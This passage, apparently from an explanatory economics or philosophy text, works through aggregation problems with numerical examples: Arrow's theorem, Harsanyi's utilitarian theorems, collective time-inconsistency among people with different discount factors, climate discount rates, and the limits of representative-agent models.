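| Nora | Lower rent | Soundproofing | Garden studio |

Luke and Nora prefer soundproofing to the studio. Luke and Matthew prefer the studio to lower rent. Matthew and Nora prefer lower rent to soundproofing. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

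If the neighbours vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, whoever sets the order decides the result. Lower rent wins if the first vote is between soundproofing and the studio, but soundproofing wins if the first vote is between the studio and lower rent. The group is in the same position as Carla with her two bets, because a trader could charge a majority for each swap.

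### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other way of combining rankings avoids every such difficulty. He considered aggregation rules for at least two people and at least three options, and asked them to meet five conditions:

- The rule gives an answer whatever consistent rankings people have.
- The answer is itself a complete and transitive ranking.
- The rule meets the Pareto condition, so a unanimous preference prevails.
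- How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- The rule is not dictatorial.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. A points system avoids cycles but breaks the independence condition. Suppose a first choice earns two points and a second choice one. Luke and Nora both rank soundproofing first, the studio second and lower rent third, while Matthew has the ranking in the table. Soundproofing and the studio tie at 4 points each. If Matthew now decides he prefers soundproofing to lower rent, soundproofing wins by 5 to 4, although nobody has changed how they rank soundproofing against the studio.

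The cycle is also key to one proof of the theorem. A group is decisive if the collective ranking places one option above another whenever everyone in the group does, whatever other people think. The Pareto condition makes the whole society decisive. Suppose we split any decisive group of two or more people into two parts, and one part has Luke's ranking, the other has Matthew's, and everyone outside the group has Nora's. Both parts prefer the studio to lower rent, so the collective ranking must place the studio higher.

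If the ranking also places the studio above soundproofing, it matches the preference of Matthew's part of the group against everyone else's. If it doesn't, soundproofing ranks at least as high as the studio, so by transitivity it ranks above lower rent, which matches the preference of Luke's part against everyone else's. Either way, a smaller group gets its way on one pair of options although everyone else disagrees. By the independence condition, it would do so whatever people thought about the third option. A further step of the proof extends this result to every pair, so the smaller group is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

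This result gives some indirect support to using one agent as the standard for all. If a standard has to be built from rankings alone, following a single person is the only method that always satisfies the other four conditions.

### Adding up Ana and Ben

Utility functions contain more information than rankings, but the result of adding them up depends on how each one is scaled. Ana values B at 6 and the gamble between A and C at 5, while Ben values B at 4 and the gamble at 5, so both options total 10. Rescaling either function breaks the tie without changing that person's preferences.

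| Scales | B for certain | Gamble | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 + 4 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Tie |
| Ana's u becomes 2u + 3 | 15 + 4 = 19 | 13 + 5 = 18 | B |
| Ben's u becomes 2u | 6 + 8 = 14 | 5 + 10 = 15 | Gamble |

The 3 makes no difference, because it adds the same amount to both options. B has the higher total exactly when Ana's multiplier is larger than Ben's. We therefore can't use the sum to decide whether Ana's preference should prevail over Ben's, because whoever chooses the multipliers has already decided that.

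Arrow's problem also remains when we use utilities instead of rankings, if the rule has to ignore anything that depends on the choice of scale. Sen proved a version of this in 1970. One way to avoid the problem is to compare utilities between people, and several methods do this without claiming to observe people's minds directly.

### Setting the worst to 0 and the best to 1

One popular method sets everyone's worst outcome to 0 and their best to 1 before adding utilities. This gives each person the same range of influence, as in a vote where people score every candidate between 0 and 1. Ana and Ben's scales already have equal ranges, so the method leaves them tied.

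The obvious objection is that people may have very different amounts at stake. If the best and worst outcomes are life and death for Ben but two flavours of ice cream for Ana, the method still gives them the same range. Defenders can say that equal influence is fair when nobody can measure the stakes, but that does not show that the gains are equal.

The method also depends on which outcomes set the ends of the scale. If we add an outcome D that Ana values at −10 and Ben finds just as bad as C, Ana's range becomes 20 points. On the new scale, B is worth 0.8 to her and the gamble 0.75, while Ben's values remain 0.4 and 0.5. The gamble then has the higher total, 1.25 to 1.2, although neither Ana nor Ben would ever choose D.

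Peitler and Schlag develop one rule that counts D even when it isn't on offer and one that doesn't. They separate two requirements in Arrow's framework that the pairwise condition in the list above combines. The collective ranking can't depend on what people think of unavailable options, and it can't change when the set of available options, the menu, gets smaller. Relaxing either requirement allows a rule that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, respects unanimous preferences and treats everyone alike. If there are enough possible options, exactly one rule satisfies each resulting set of conditions. The rule that ignores unavailable options adds up utilities that run from 0 to 1 over the menu, and the other adds up utilities that run from 0 to 1 over everything that could have been on it.

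An example of Sen's supports letting the choice between two options depend on what else is on the menu. A polite guest may leave the last apple in the bowl but take one if there are two. Whether it is decent for her to take an apple depends on what else is there, and what is fair for a group could also depend on the other options.

But normalising over the menu gives the wrong answer in the kindergarten case. With only x and y available, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so x wins by 4 to 1 and the fifth child dies for the sake of four toys. Normalising over all conceivable options gives the right answer, because these include outcomes in which one of the other children dies, so losing a single toy barely lowers their scores. Someone has to decide what is conceivable, though. Peitler and Schlag criticise a rival theory because it would let a planner justify almost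 anything by handpicking the relevant outcomes, and a milder form of that criticism applies to their own rule.

Peitler and Schlag use the example of a firm that sells to students and adults to show how the rule could affect policy. The firm charges students $20 and adults $35 if it may set separate prices, and charges everyone $30 if it may not. Economists often measure the benefit to buyers by consumer surplus, which is what people would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. Total consumer surplus is $82,500 with a single price and $71,250 with separate prices, so a single price is better on this measure. Peitler and Schlag instead measure each group's surplus as a fraction of what it would get if the product were sold at cost. That fraction is 0.25 for both groups with separate prices, while a single price gives students about 0.06 and adults about 0.33. If there are equal numbers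 of students and adults, separate prices are better on Peitler and Schlag's measure.

Measuring in dollars gives extra weight to people who can pay more. The 0–1 scale removes that advantage, but it doesn't help Luke and Matthew divide the evenings. With all four outcomes included, a solo by Matthew totals 1.5 and a solo by Luke about 1.22, so Matthew should play every evening. If the solos are the only options, they tie, and every division of the evenings is equally good.

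### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for adding people's utilities. His aggregation theorem of 1955 assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the group's ranking satisfies them too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' functions, possibly plus a constant. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, but others have since proved the theorem in several ways.

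Ana and Ben can illustrate why it holds. Suppose another outcome, E, is worth 4 to Ana and 6 to Ben. A coin toss between B and E has an expected utility of 5 for each of them, and so does a coin toss between A and C. Both are indifferent between the two tosses, so the group must be too. If the group's function assigns 0 to C and 10 to A, its values for B and E must add up to 10. A value of 5.5 for B therefore means a value of 4.5 for E, and a weighted sum with 0.75 for Ana and 0.25 for Ben gives both values.

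The theorem establishes the form of the group's function but not the weights. Ana's weight could be three or a hundred times Ben's without breaking any of the conditions. Peitler and Schlag start from Harsanyi's result and use their extra axioms to fix the weights.

The theorem also relies on people agreeing about the probabilities. Peitler and Schlag cite work by the economist Philippe Mongin showing that when people have different beliefs as well as different tastes, a group generally can't both maximise expected utility and respect every unanimous preference. For example, two people might both want to bet against each other because each is sure of winning.

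### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's other argument, which he first gave in 1953, does supply weights. He imagines an impartial observer who has to choose for a society without knowing who in it she will be. She assumes she has an equal chance of being each person, with that person's circumstances and tastes. If she satisfies the usual axioms, she will choose whatever gives the highest average utility.

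When the observer considers B, she imagines a 50 per cent chance of having B as Ana and a 50 per cent chance of having it as Ben. To work out B's expected utility, she needs to compare having B as Ana with having B as Ben. Harsanyi gives her what philosophers call extended preferences, which rank combinations of a situation and a person to be in it. She might think that the difference between A and C matters twice as much for Ben as for Ana. On her scale, B is then worth 6 as Ana and 8 as Ben, an average of 7. The gamble is worth 5 as Ana and 10 as Ben, an average of 7.5, so she chooses the gamble.

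This makes one agent's preferences the standard for everyone. The observer has to change her verdict if Ana's tastes change, so she is not a dictator in Arrow's sense. But the observer alone decides how Ana's gains compare with Ben's, so her authority depends on whether other people have a reason to accept her comparison.

### A coin toss for the last evening

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's approach ignores the value of giving people a fair chance. Suppose Luke and Matthew have only one evening left in the building, and the group's function ranks the two solos equally. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin for the evening is exactly as good as giving it to Luke. Many people would say that the toss is better because it gives Matthew a chance. If they are right, a reasonable group ranking violates independence, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply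 to it.

In 1975 Harsanyi replied that people who act on behalf of others should meet higher standards of rationality than in private life, so a government should not drop an axiom that an individual should follow. He also doubted that randomising makes a decision fairer. Even if it did, he thought another lottery would be unnecessary, because we can regard birth as a lottery that already gave everyone an equal chance of being anyone.

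This would probably not console Matthew, who never experienced the lottery of birth and can see the coin. But on Diamond's view, if a toss is better than giving Luke the evening, Matthew could ask for another toss on the same grounds after the coin lands in Luke's favour. The natural answer, that Matthew has already had his chance, treats "Luke plays after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Luke plays because someone picked him". If these are different outcomes, the group can prefer the toss and still satisfy independence, but utilities must then depend on how a decision was made as well as on who got what.

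### Are the sums really sums of well-being?

Sen and the economist John Weymark accept the mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. They argue that a function can represent a person's preferences between lotteries without measuring how well off she is.

Suppose well-being is a real quantity and Ana and Ben are both cautious about risking it, so the utility that represents each one's choices is the square root of their well-being. Under one policy, they each have a well-being of 49. Under another, Ana has 4 and Ben has 100. Their utilities add up to 7 + 7 = 14 under the equal policy and 2 + 10 = 12 under the unequal one, but their total well-being is 98 under the equal policy and 104 under the unequal one. Harsanyi's sum therefore favours the equal policy and a utilitarian's sum favours the unequal one,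 although each is meant to add up what is good for people.

Harsanyi replied that a person's choices between lotteries do reveal how much the outcomes matter to her, as long as she isn't enjoying or dreading the gamble itself. Someone who accepts a serious risk for a prize shows that the prize is very important to her. This is plausible in many cases, but it assumes that caution about well-being only ever reflects how much well-being the outcomes contain, which Sen and Weymark deny.

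If Ana's 6 only summarises her preferences, the weighted sum is only a convenient way to write down a group ranking. If the 6 stands for something in her mind, Harsanyi still has to show that the lottery procedure measures it.

### Whose extended preferences?

The impartial observer gives everyone a shared standard only if all observers would rank the lives the same way. Harsanyi thought they would if they knew enough. People prefer different things because of causes such as their biology and upbringing, so an observer who imagines being Ben has to imagine having his upbringing too. Once the descriptions of the lives include every cause of people's preferences, Harsanyi argued, nothing is left to make observers disagree.

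In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) rejects arguments of this kind. He explains elsewhere that the causal argument confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Suppose Luke and Matthew each compare, as the observer, a pianist's life, lived with a pianist's tastes, to a trumpeter's life, lived with a trumpeter's tastes. Luke may rank the pianist's life higher because he grew up listening to Schubert. We can add that childhood to the description of the pianist's life, so that both men are comparing the same things. But only Luke had that childhood himself, and it can still affect his ranking, so the two men can know everything about both lives and still disagree.

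Broome concludes more broadly that preferences are not the only source of information about people's well-being. If they were, there would be no basis for comparing one person's well-being with another's, and he thinks such comparisons are possible.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, find the idea of imagining oneself as someone else less puzzling than other philosophers have supposed. But they conclude that extended preferences are not a promising basis for comparing people's well-being if well-being consists in getting what one prefers.

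If observers differ, combining their extended preferences into a single set of comparisons is another aggregation problem, and Greaves and Lederman show that a difficulty related to Arrow's theorem arises for it. They consider three ways around it and recommend looking for rules that violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Such a rule would still have to settle cases like Ana and Ben's. There, both observers imagine an equal chance of being either person, but one who doubles Ben's utilities chooses the gamble, while one who doubles Ana's chooses B.

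## A household with two discount rates

Luke and Matthew had to divide evenings that were all alike, but a couple deciding how much to save has to compare this year with later ones. The two may care about the future to different degrees, sometimes with good reason. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man has, on average, about 50 per cent more years left to live than he does. Economists often treat such a couple as a single agent with one utility function. Jackson and Yariv show that this can fail even if neither spouse ever changes their mind.

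### Discount factors and present bias

A discount factor is the number by which a person multiplies utility for each period she has to wait for it. With a factor of 0.9 a day, 10 units of utility are worth 10 today, 9 if they arrive tomorrow and 8.1 if they arrive the day after. Economists call this exponential discounting. According to *Measuring Time Preferences*, by Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, almost all economists in the early 1980s accepted it as their model of how people make choices over time.

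Someone who discounts exponentially is time-consistent, meaning that a plan she judges best today will still seem best to her when the time comes to carry it out. Delaying two options by the same number of days multiplies their values by the same factor, so their order stays the same. If she prefers 10 units today to 15 tomorrow, she also prefers 10 units in 100 days to 15 in 101 days.

Many people don't behave like this. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki describe someone who prefers one unit now to two tomorrow, but prefers two units in two days to one in one day. If she has the same preferences tomorrow, she will take the one unit instead of waiting as she planned. This pattern is called present bias. A common model multiplies the utility of everything after the present by an extra factor, β, which is less than 1. Impatience alone doesn't make anyone inconsistent, since a person with a very low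 discount factor may stick to every plan she makes.

Present bias is hard to measure with money. If people can borrow and save, their choices between payments on different dates should depend on market interest rates rather than their patience, as *How soon is now?* explains. Many experiments also left a delay before the earliest payment, so none of the money was immediate. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela removed that delay in an experiment in Kenya by sending money straight to people's phones. Their estimates of β from the choices of 291 participants ranged from 0.901 to 0.937. At those values, it takes between 107 and 111 units of utility later to match 100 units now, before any ordinary discounting.

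In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) avoided the problem with money by having people schedule real work. They found very little inconsistency in people's choices about payments and considerably more in the same people's choices about effort. So although everyone in Jackson and Yariv's example is consistent over time, some real people are not, and how inconsistent they are depends on what they are choosing.

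### Constantine and Patience

Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5, and Patience has one of 0.8. They share everything, enjoy it equally, and make decisions by adding up their utilities. Suppose they can each have 10 units of utility on one day or 15 units the next day.

| Choice | 10 units sooner | 15 units later | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 10 + 10 = 20 | 7.5 + 12 = 19.5 | Sooner |
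| Tomorrow or the day after | 5 + 8 = 13 | 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35 | Later |

If the offer starts tomorrow, they plan to wait for the 15 units. But when tomorrow comes and they add up their utilities again, the total is 20 for taking the 10 units immediately and 19.5 for waiting, so they take the 10. The couple is inconsistent even though each partner is consistent, since Constantine on his own would always take the 10 units and Patience on her own would always wait.

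The reversal happens because Constantine's utilities shrink faster with delay than Patience's do, so her preferences count for more in decisions about the distant future. Between today and tomorrow, the couple's combined discount factor is the average of theirs, 0.65. Between tomorrow and the day after, it is 0.89/1.3, or about 0.68, and it gets closer to 0.8 the further ahead they look. Waiting a day for 15 units instead of taking 10 is worthwhile only if the factor is above two thirds.

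Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of utilities is present-biased if it gives weight to two people with different discount factors. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) generalises this result beyond exponential discounters. Jackson and Yariv also suggest that a single person may contain several motives that differ in patience. If so, the present bias found in experiments on individuals could arise in the same way as the couple's.

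### No fair rule with a single discount factor

Constantine and Patience's joint choices would still be time-inconsistent if, instead of adding up their utilities, they maximised the utility of whichever of them is worse off or penalised inequality. Jackson and Yariv proved in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) that if people have different discount factors, every collective utility function that meets the Pareto condition and isn't dictatorial must be time-inconsistent.

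The proof starts from a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who showed that a utility function meeting the conditions Jackson and Yariv call time consistency has to use one constant discount factor. So the couple have to pick a single factor. If they pick 0.9, which is higher than either of theirs, they will turn down 10 units today for 12 tomorrow, although both of them would rather have the 10. If they pick a factor below 0.5, they can end up taking a smaller amount today when both would rather wait for a larger one.

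A number in between seems more promising, but it fails too. Suppose they pick 0.65, and someone offers them a deal that gives each of them 41 more units today, 130 fewer tomorrow and 100 more the day after. The value of the deal is:

- For Constantine: 41 − 0.5 × 130 + 0.25 × 100 = 1
- For Patience: 41 − 0.8 × 130 + 0.64 × 100 = 1
- For the couple, at 0.65: 41 − 0.65 × 130 + 0.4225 × 100 = −1.25

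Constantine likes the deal mainly because of the early gain, and Patience likes it because the last gain makes up for most of the loss. They both want it, but their collective utility function ranks it below no deal, which violates the Pareto condition. We can construct a similar deal for any other number between 0.5 and 0.8, so the couple can only use 0.5 or 0.8. The proof then shows that, for what happens on each day, they must also adopt the utility function of the spouse whose number they use, which makes that spouse a dictator.

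The theorem applies only when decisions affect more than two periods and people differ in patience. With only two periods, the average discount factor would work. If Constantine and Patience had the same discount factor but different tastes, they could average their utilities for each day and remain consistent.

One might hope that a vote would favor someone with moderate views. Suppose the couple have a daughter, Mia, whose discount factor is 0.65, and all three vote on the deal above, a second deal, and making no change.

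| | Today | Tomorrow | Day after | Constantine | Mia | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First deal | +41 | −130 | +100 | +1 | −1.25 | +1 |
| Second deal | +46 | −130 | +90 | +3.5 | −0.48 | −0.4 |

Constantine and Patience prefer the first deal to no change. Constantine and Mia prefer the second deal to the first. Mia and Patience prefer no change to the second deal. The family's majority preferences form a cycle like the one over the landlord's improvements, even though its members differ only in how patient they are. Jackson and Yariv show that majority voting leads to such cycles whenever no majority shares a discount factor, unless something restricts the plans on offer.

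### Playing the planner

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people decide for a group whose members have different discount factors. The working paper describes six sessions with 60 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each participant made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three other people. The computer then paired participants at random, and each received what the other's choice gave to one member of the group, so nobody could benefit from their own decisions.

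To keep participants' own impatience from affecting the results, the researchers built the discounting into the payments. In one pair of choices, the first member of the group had a discount factor of 0.2 and the second had 0.9. The third received 80 whatever the planner chose. The planner chose between 105 tokens in the first period and 160 in the second, and then between the same amounts one period later. Participants saw only what each option was worth to each member.

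| Option | First member | Second member | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens at once | 105 | 105 | 210 |
| 160 tokens one period later | 32 | 144 | 176 |
| 105 tokens after one period | 21 | 95 | 116 |
| 160 tokens after two periods | 6 | 130 | 136 |

A planner who cares only about the sum takes the 105 tokens in the first choice and the 160 tokens in the second. More than a third of participants did this. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports that, across all the choices of this kind, three quarters of planners were present-biased and under 2 per cent, or one person in a sample of 60, were consistent. About a third acted as if they were maximising the total, and the others also gave some weight to how equal the payments were.

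The experiment isolates the effect of combining different discount factors, since the planners had no rewards of their own to be impatient about. But because they saw only the final values, they may not have thought they were making decisions about time. In additional sessions, the researchers showed participants the tokens and the discount factors, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in the original sessions.

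### Keeping plans by shifting the weights

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, accept the mathematics but argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines separate properties. They distinguish three:

- Time consistency: if a plan is best today, carrying on with it is still best tomorrow.
- Stationarity: on any given day, delaying two options equally doesn't change which of them is better.
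- Time invariance: the ranking depends on how far away things are and not on the date, so the couple judge tomorrow's future tomorrow exactly as they judge today's future today.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. All three hold for a single person who discounts exponentially, so the differences between them are easy to overlook. A couple with different discount factors can't have stationarity unless one of them is a dictator, but they can still be time-consistent if they give up time invariance.

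To do this, they have to change each person's weight over time. Each day, they multiply Constantine's weight by 0.5 and Patience's by 0.8, then rescale the weights to add up to one. Suppose they planned to wait for the 15 units, and it is now the next day. With the new weights, before rescaling, taking 10 units is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 13, and waiting is worth 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.8 × 12 = 13.35. These totals are the same as the day before, so they still choose to wait.

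| Day | Constantine's weight | Patience's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 38% | 62% |
| 2 | 28% | 72% |
| 5 | 9% | 91% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |

Millner and Heal point out that this is equivalent to giving Patience and Constantine equal weight permanently and measuring each person's utility over the whole period from day 0. Constantine's preferences had the most influence in the first few days because he cared most about those days. Patience's influence grows after that, which might look like a slow transfer of power, but their weights stay equal throughout.

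Millner and Heal defend the idea with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A time-consistent planner gives each of them half and never needs to return. A time-invariant planner also starts with equal shares, but returns ten years later and finds that Ada has spent most of her money. As the past can't be changed, she takes some of Bertha's savings and divides what is left equally again. Millner and Heal expect most people to think this unfair to Bertha.

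The story is persuasive because Ada has already enjoyed her share. It is less clear what share Constantine has had, since he and Patience consume everything together. On day 10 he cares about that day as much as she does, but his wishes count for a hundredth of the total because he cared so little about it on day 0. He could object, as Fernando's retired self might, that an earlier self gave away his influence. The rule also depends on when the couple start counting. An inheritance has a natural starting date, but a marriage has several possible ones and a country has no obvious one.

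Millner and Heal acknowledge that we can't tell from Constantine's and Patience's own choices whether the couple should be time-consistent or time-invariant, because each partner is individually both. They conclude that the decision is ethical. Their 2018 paper, *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, therefore shows that a consistent collective function is possible, but not that the couple's utility functions require it.

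Under their distinction, the planner experiment is strong evidence that the planners violated stationarity, but it did not test time consistency, because participants chose between fixed streams of payments and never returned to a decision after some time had passed. A test of time consistency would have to give the group its first payment and then ask the planner to choose again.

### What couples and groups do

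Millner and Heal cite a 2014 study of household spending in which Abi Adams and colleagues rejected a model with a single discount factor and fixed weights. The data fitted much better if household members had different discount factors and the weights shifted towards the more patient person. Adams and colleagues took this as a sign of inconsistency, but Millner and Heal see it as how a time-consistent household would behave.

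IGC (2024), a policy brief from the International Growth Centre, describes a field experiment in which 425 female community health workers in Pakistan allocated work over three weeks, both individually and in randomly formed groups. The groups were more present-biased than the individuals, and differences in members' discount rates and bargaining power helped explain this. But a group's present bias came mostly from its most present-biased member, so it did not result simply from combining people who were each consistent over time.

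In all of these models, Constantine and Patience each bring a fixed utility function to the household. Economists often go further and assume that people have the same preferences whether they are single or in a couple. This lets them use what single people buy to infer what each spouse wants, which is hard to infer from the couple's joint purchases alone.

Hubner (2026) tests this assumption in *It's complicated*. He takes a couple he calls Zeus and Hera and imagines replacing their preferences with those of a single man, Apollo, and a single woman, Athena. He then asks whether two people with these preferences could have made the couple's purchases without passing up an opportunity that both would have liked. If not, at least one spouse's preferences must differ from those of their single counterpart.

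One mismatch proves little, because people differ anyway. Hubner therefore asks whether any mixture of matching foursomes, each made up of a couple, a single man and a single woman, could produce the overall pattern of purchases. With three sets of prices, a foursome can behave in 2,097,152 possible ways, and only 2,996 of them pass his check for stable preferences. He rejects the assumption of stable preferences in Dutch, Russian and Spanish data.

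Hubner compares couples with single people and doesn't follow the same people as they form couples, so his result doesn't show that moving in together changes people. Those who form couples may have had different preferences all along. His test also concerns which goods people buy, not how patient they are. Still, if people's preferences change when they form a couple, it is unclear whether the household should combine the utility functions they arrived with or the ones they have now.

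### One discount rate for the climate

Governments face a larger version of the couple's problem when they decide how much to spend on limiting climate change. Most of the costs come early, and many of the benefits arrive after the people who paid are dead. Officials usually use a discount rate to compare the two. At a rate of 5 per cent a year, each year of delay divides a benefit's present value by 1.05. A million dollars in 100 years is worth about $138,000 today at 2 per cent, $52,000 at 3 per cent and $1,150 at 7 per cent, so the choice of rate can decide whether a policy looks worthwhile.

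Suppose half of a country's citizens favour a discount rate of 1 per cent and half favour 5 per cent, and a planner averages their discount factors.

| Years ahead | Average discount factor | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.971 | 3.0% |
| 50 | 0.348 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0.189 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0.025 | 1.2% |

The planner's rate falls with distance because the patient citizens dominate decisions about the far future. Consider a sea wall that costs 100 units of utility to build and provides 250 units 50 years later. If the planner builds it now, the benefit is worth 250 × 0.348, or about 87, which is less than the cost. If she plans to build it in 50 years, the cost is worth about 35 today and the benefit about 47, so the plan looks worthwhile. But if the planner in 50 years uses the same averages, she will also prefer to leave the wall to her successors, so each generation could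 approve the wall for the next one without anyone ever building it.

In 2003 the British Treasury adopted a declining discount rate, which starts at 3.5 per cent and falls in steps for effects more than 30 years away. Its main reason was uncertainty about the future, but averaging over possible rates has much the same mathematical effect as averaging over the rates of people who disagree. Such a schedule can lead to reversals if officials restart it with each new decision instead of tying it to fixed calendar dates.

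Experts disagree about the right rate too. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 of them for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median recommendation was 2 per cent, which more than three quarters found acceptable. They disagreed more about the reasons for it, which include impatience, the prospect that later generations will be richer, and the return on other investments. A government that adopts 2 per cent therefore has a standard that many experts can accept, but it could lose their support if one of these considerations changed.

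*Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) notes that political turnover can also make a government's plans inconsistent. In 2023 the United States government lowered the main discount rate in its guidance for assessing regulations to 2 per cent. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance, which uses rates of 3 and 7 per cent.

Millner and Heal imagine a country that discovers a huge oil deposit, where the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. Some want to leave plenty for later generations and others don't. Millner and Heal think that time invariance describes this kind of decision better than it describes a family's. Each generation will probably weigh its own members' opinions afresh, because earlier citizens are no longer there to defend their plans. This prediction about politics doesn't show that the result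 is fair.

As an ethical standard, Millner and Heal describe a planner who adds up everyone's lifetime utility, including that of people not yet born. She applies each person's discount factor only to that person's own life. How much later generations count is a separate ethical judgment, and she ignores what living citizens think about it. The planner can then be time-consistent, and people's impatience about their own pensions is no longer a reason to care less about people in the next century. But somebody still has to choose how much weight each generation gets, because the citizens' utility functions don't determine it.

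In 2018, the economists Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke proposed weakening the Pareto condition instead. Their planner has to follow a unanimous preference only if people in every generation share it. She can then use a single discount factor without ignoring anyone, but over a long enough horizon she generally has to be more patient than the most patient citizen. She may therefore reject a policy that everyone alive today prefers, for the sake of future generations.

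## The consumer who stands for an economy

Choosing one discount rate for a country means treating its citizens as one person for that purpose. Economists often go further and model all the consumers in an economy as a representative agent, an invented consumer who earns the country's whole income and buys everything its people buy. They work out how this consumer would respond to a tax or a change in interest rates, and sometimes which policy she would prefer. If her preference were a reliable guide, one agent's utility function could be the standard for millions of people.

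The idea goes back at least to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881, but it became standard practice after 1976, when Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are a poor guide to new policies because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Economists responded by building their models from individual choices. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains why they so often ended up with only one individual. They wanted each model to have a single equilibrium (one set of prices at which supply matches demand) and the economy to return to it after a disturbance. Otherwise, it makes little sense to compare equilibria before and after a policy change. A textbook consumer's demand has the properties that guarantee such an equilibrium, but the total demand of many textbook consumers may not have them.

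### When a crowd spends like one person

Suppose Rosa spends 30 cents of every extra dollar on food, and Sam spends 10 cents. Moving 100 dollars from Rosa to Sam leaves their total income unchanged but cuts their total spending on food by 20 dollars. A single consumer with their combined income would have no reason to buy less food, since neither her income nor any price has changed.

In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when total demand depends only on prices and total income, however people divide that income. Everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way, though their spending can still differ by a fixed amount. If Rosa spends 50 dollars plus a tenth of her income on food, and Sam spends 20 dollars plus a tenth of his, together they spend 70 dollars plus a tenth of their total income, however they divide it.

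This severely restricts what tastes people can have. According to *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018), it essentially leaves two possibilities. Either everyone has the same tastes and would buy twice as much of everything with twice the income, or everyone spends any extra income entirely on the same single good. Neither is realistic, since poor households typically spend a larger share of their income on food than rich ones do.

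Tastes can vary more if each person's share of total income never changes and each person would buy twice as much of everything with twice the income. But many policies, such as taxes and benefits, are meant to change those shares.

### Consistent shoppers with an inconsistent total

In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied how much of an individual's consistency carries over to a group without such restrictions. A small example shows how that consistency can be lost. Rosa and Sam each have 28 dollars a week to spend on tea and coffee. Rosa always buys 14 teas first and spends the rest on coffee. Sam always buys 14 coffees first and spends the rest on tea.

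| | Rosa | Sam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: coffee $1, tea $2 | 14 teas | 14 coffees, 7 teas | 14 coffees, 21 teas |
| Week 2: coffee $2, tea $1 | 7 coffees, 14 teas | 14 coffees | 21 coffees, 14 teas |

In the first week Rosa and Sam spend 56 dollars between them, but their combined drinks from the second week would have cost only 49 dollars at that week's prices. In the second week they again spend 56 dollars, when the first week's drinks would have cost 49. If one person shopped like this, she would be choosing the first basket over the second and then the second over the first, which no utility function allows if she always prefers to have more. She would be breaking the weak axiom of revealed preference, even though Rosa and Sam each obey it.

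The general results concern an economy where people trade goods they own. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount she wants minus the amount she already has. Three properties of individual excess demand carry over to the total: small price changes have small effects, the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell, and only relative prices matter. Debreu proved that no other properties do. Except at prices very close to zero, any pattern of total excess demand with these properties could come from a group of textbook consumers. So even if everyone is perfectly consistent, the economy may have many equilibria and may not return to any of them after a disturbance.

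Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that the problem remains even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income. Large differences between people can help. In an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont, total demand is well behaved if preferences are spread out enough, even if nobody maximises anything and people only stay within their budgets. At the extreme, the whole economy behaves like one textbook consumer who resembles none of its members.

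These theorems show what is possible but not how common it is. Jerison (1997) notes in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* that data on total demand over time rarely violate even a stricter version of the axiom that Rosa and Sam violated together. A utility function may therefore fit a country's spending quite well, but Grandmont's example shows that a good fit is no evidence that the function describes what anyone values.

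### A representative who disagrees with everyone

Even if a utility function fits a group's total choices, Kirman considers it fatally flawed reasoning to use that function to judge which of two situations is better for the group. He cites an example that Michael Jerison constructed in 1984, with two consumers who have fixed shares of total income and a representative who always chooses exactly what they choose in total. The representative prefers situation a to situation b, but both consumers prefer b to a.

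Kirman uses a diagram to explain how this is possible. In it, two people face the same budget, first in one situation and then in the other. We can build a similar case with numbers. Rosa still buys 14 teas before any coffee. Her new companion, Theo, insists on at least 7 coffees and 6 teas. Beyond that, he values a coffee at 1.05 teas.

| | Situation a: coffee $1, tea $1, income $20 each | Situation b: coffee $2, tea $1, income $28 each |
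|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 6 coffees, 14 teas | 7 coffees, 14 teas |
| Theo | 14 coffees, 6 teas | 7 coffees, 14 teas |
| Total | 20 coffees, 20 teas | 14 coffees, 28 teas |

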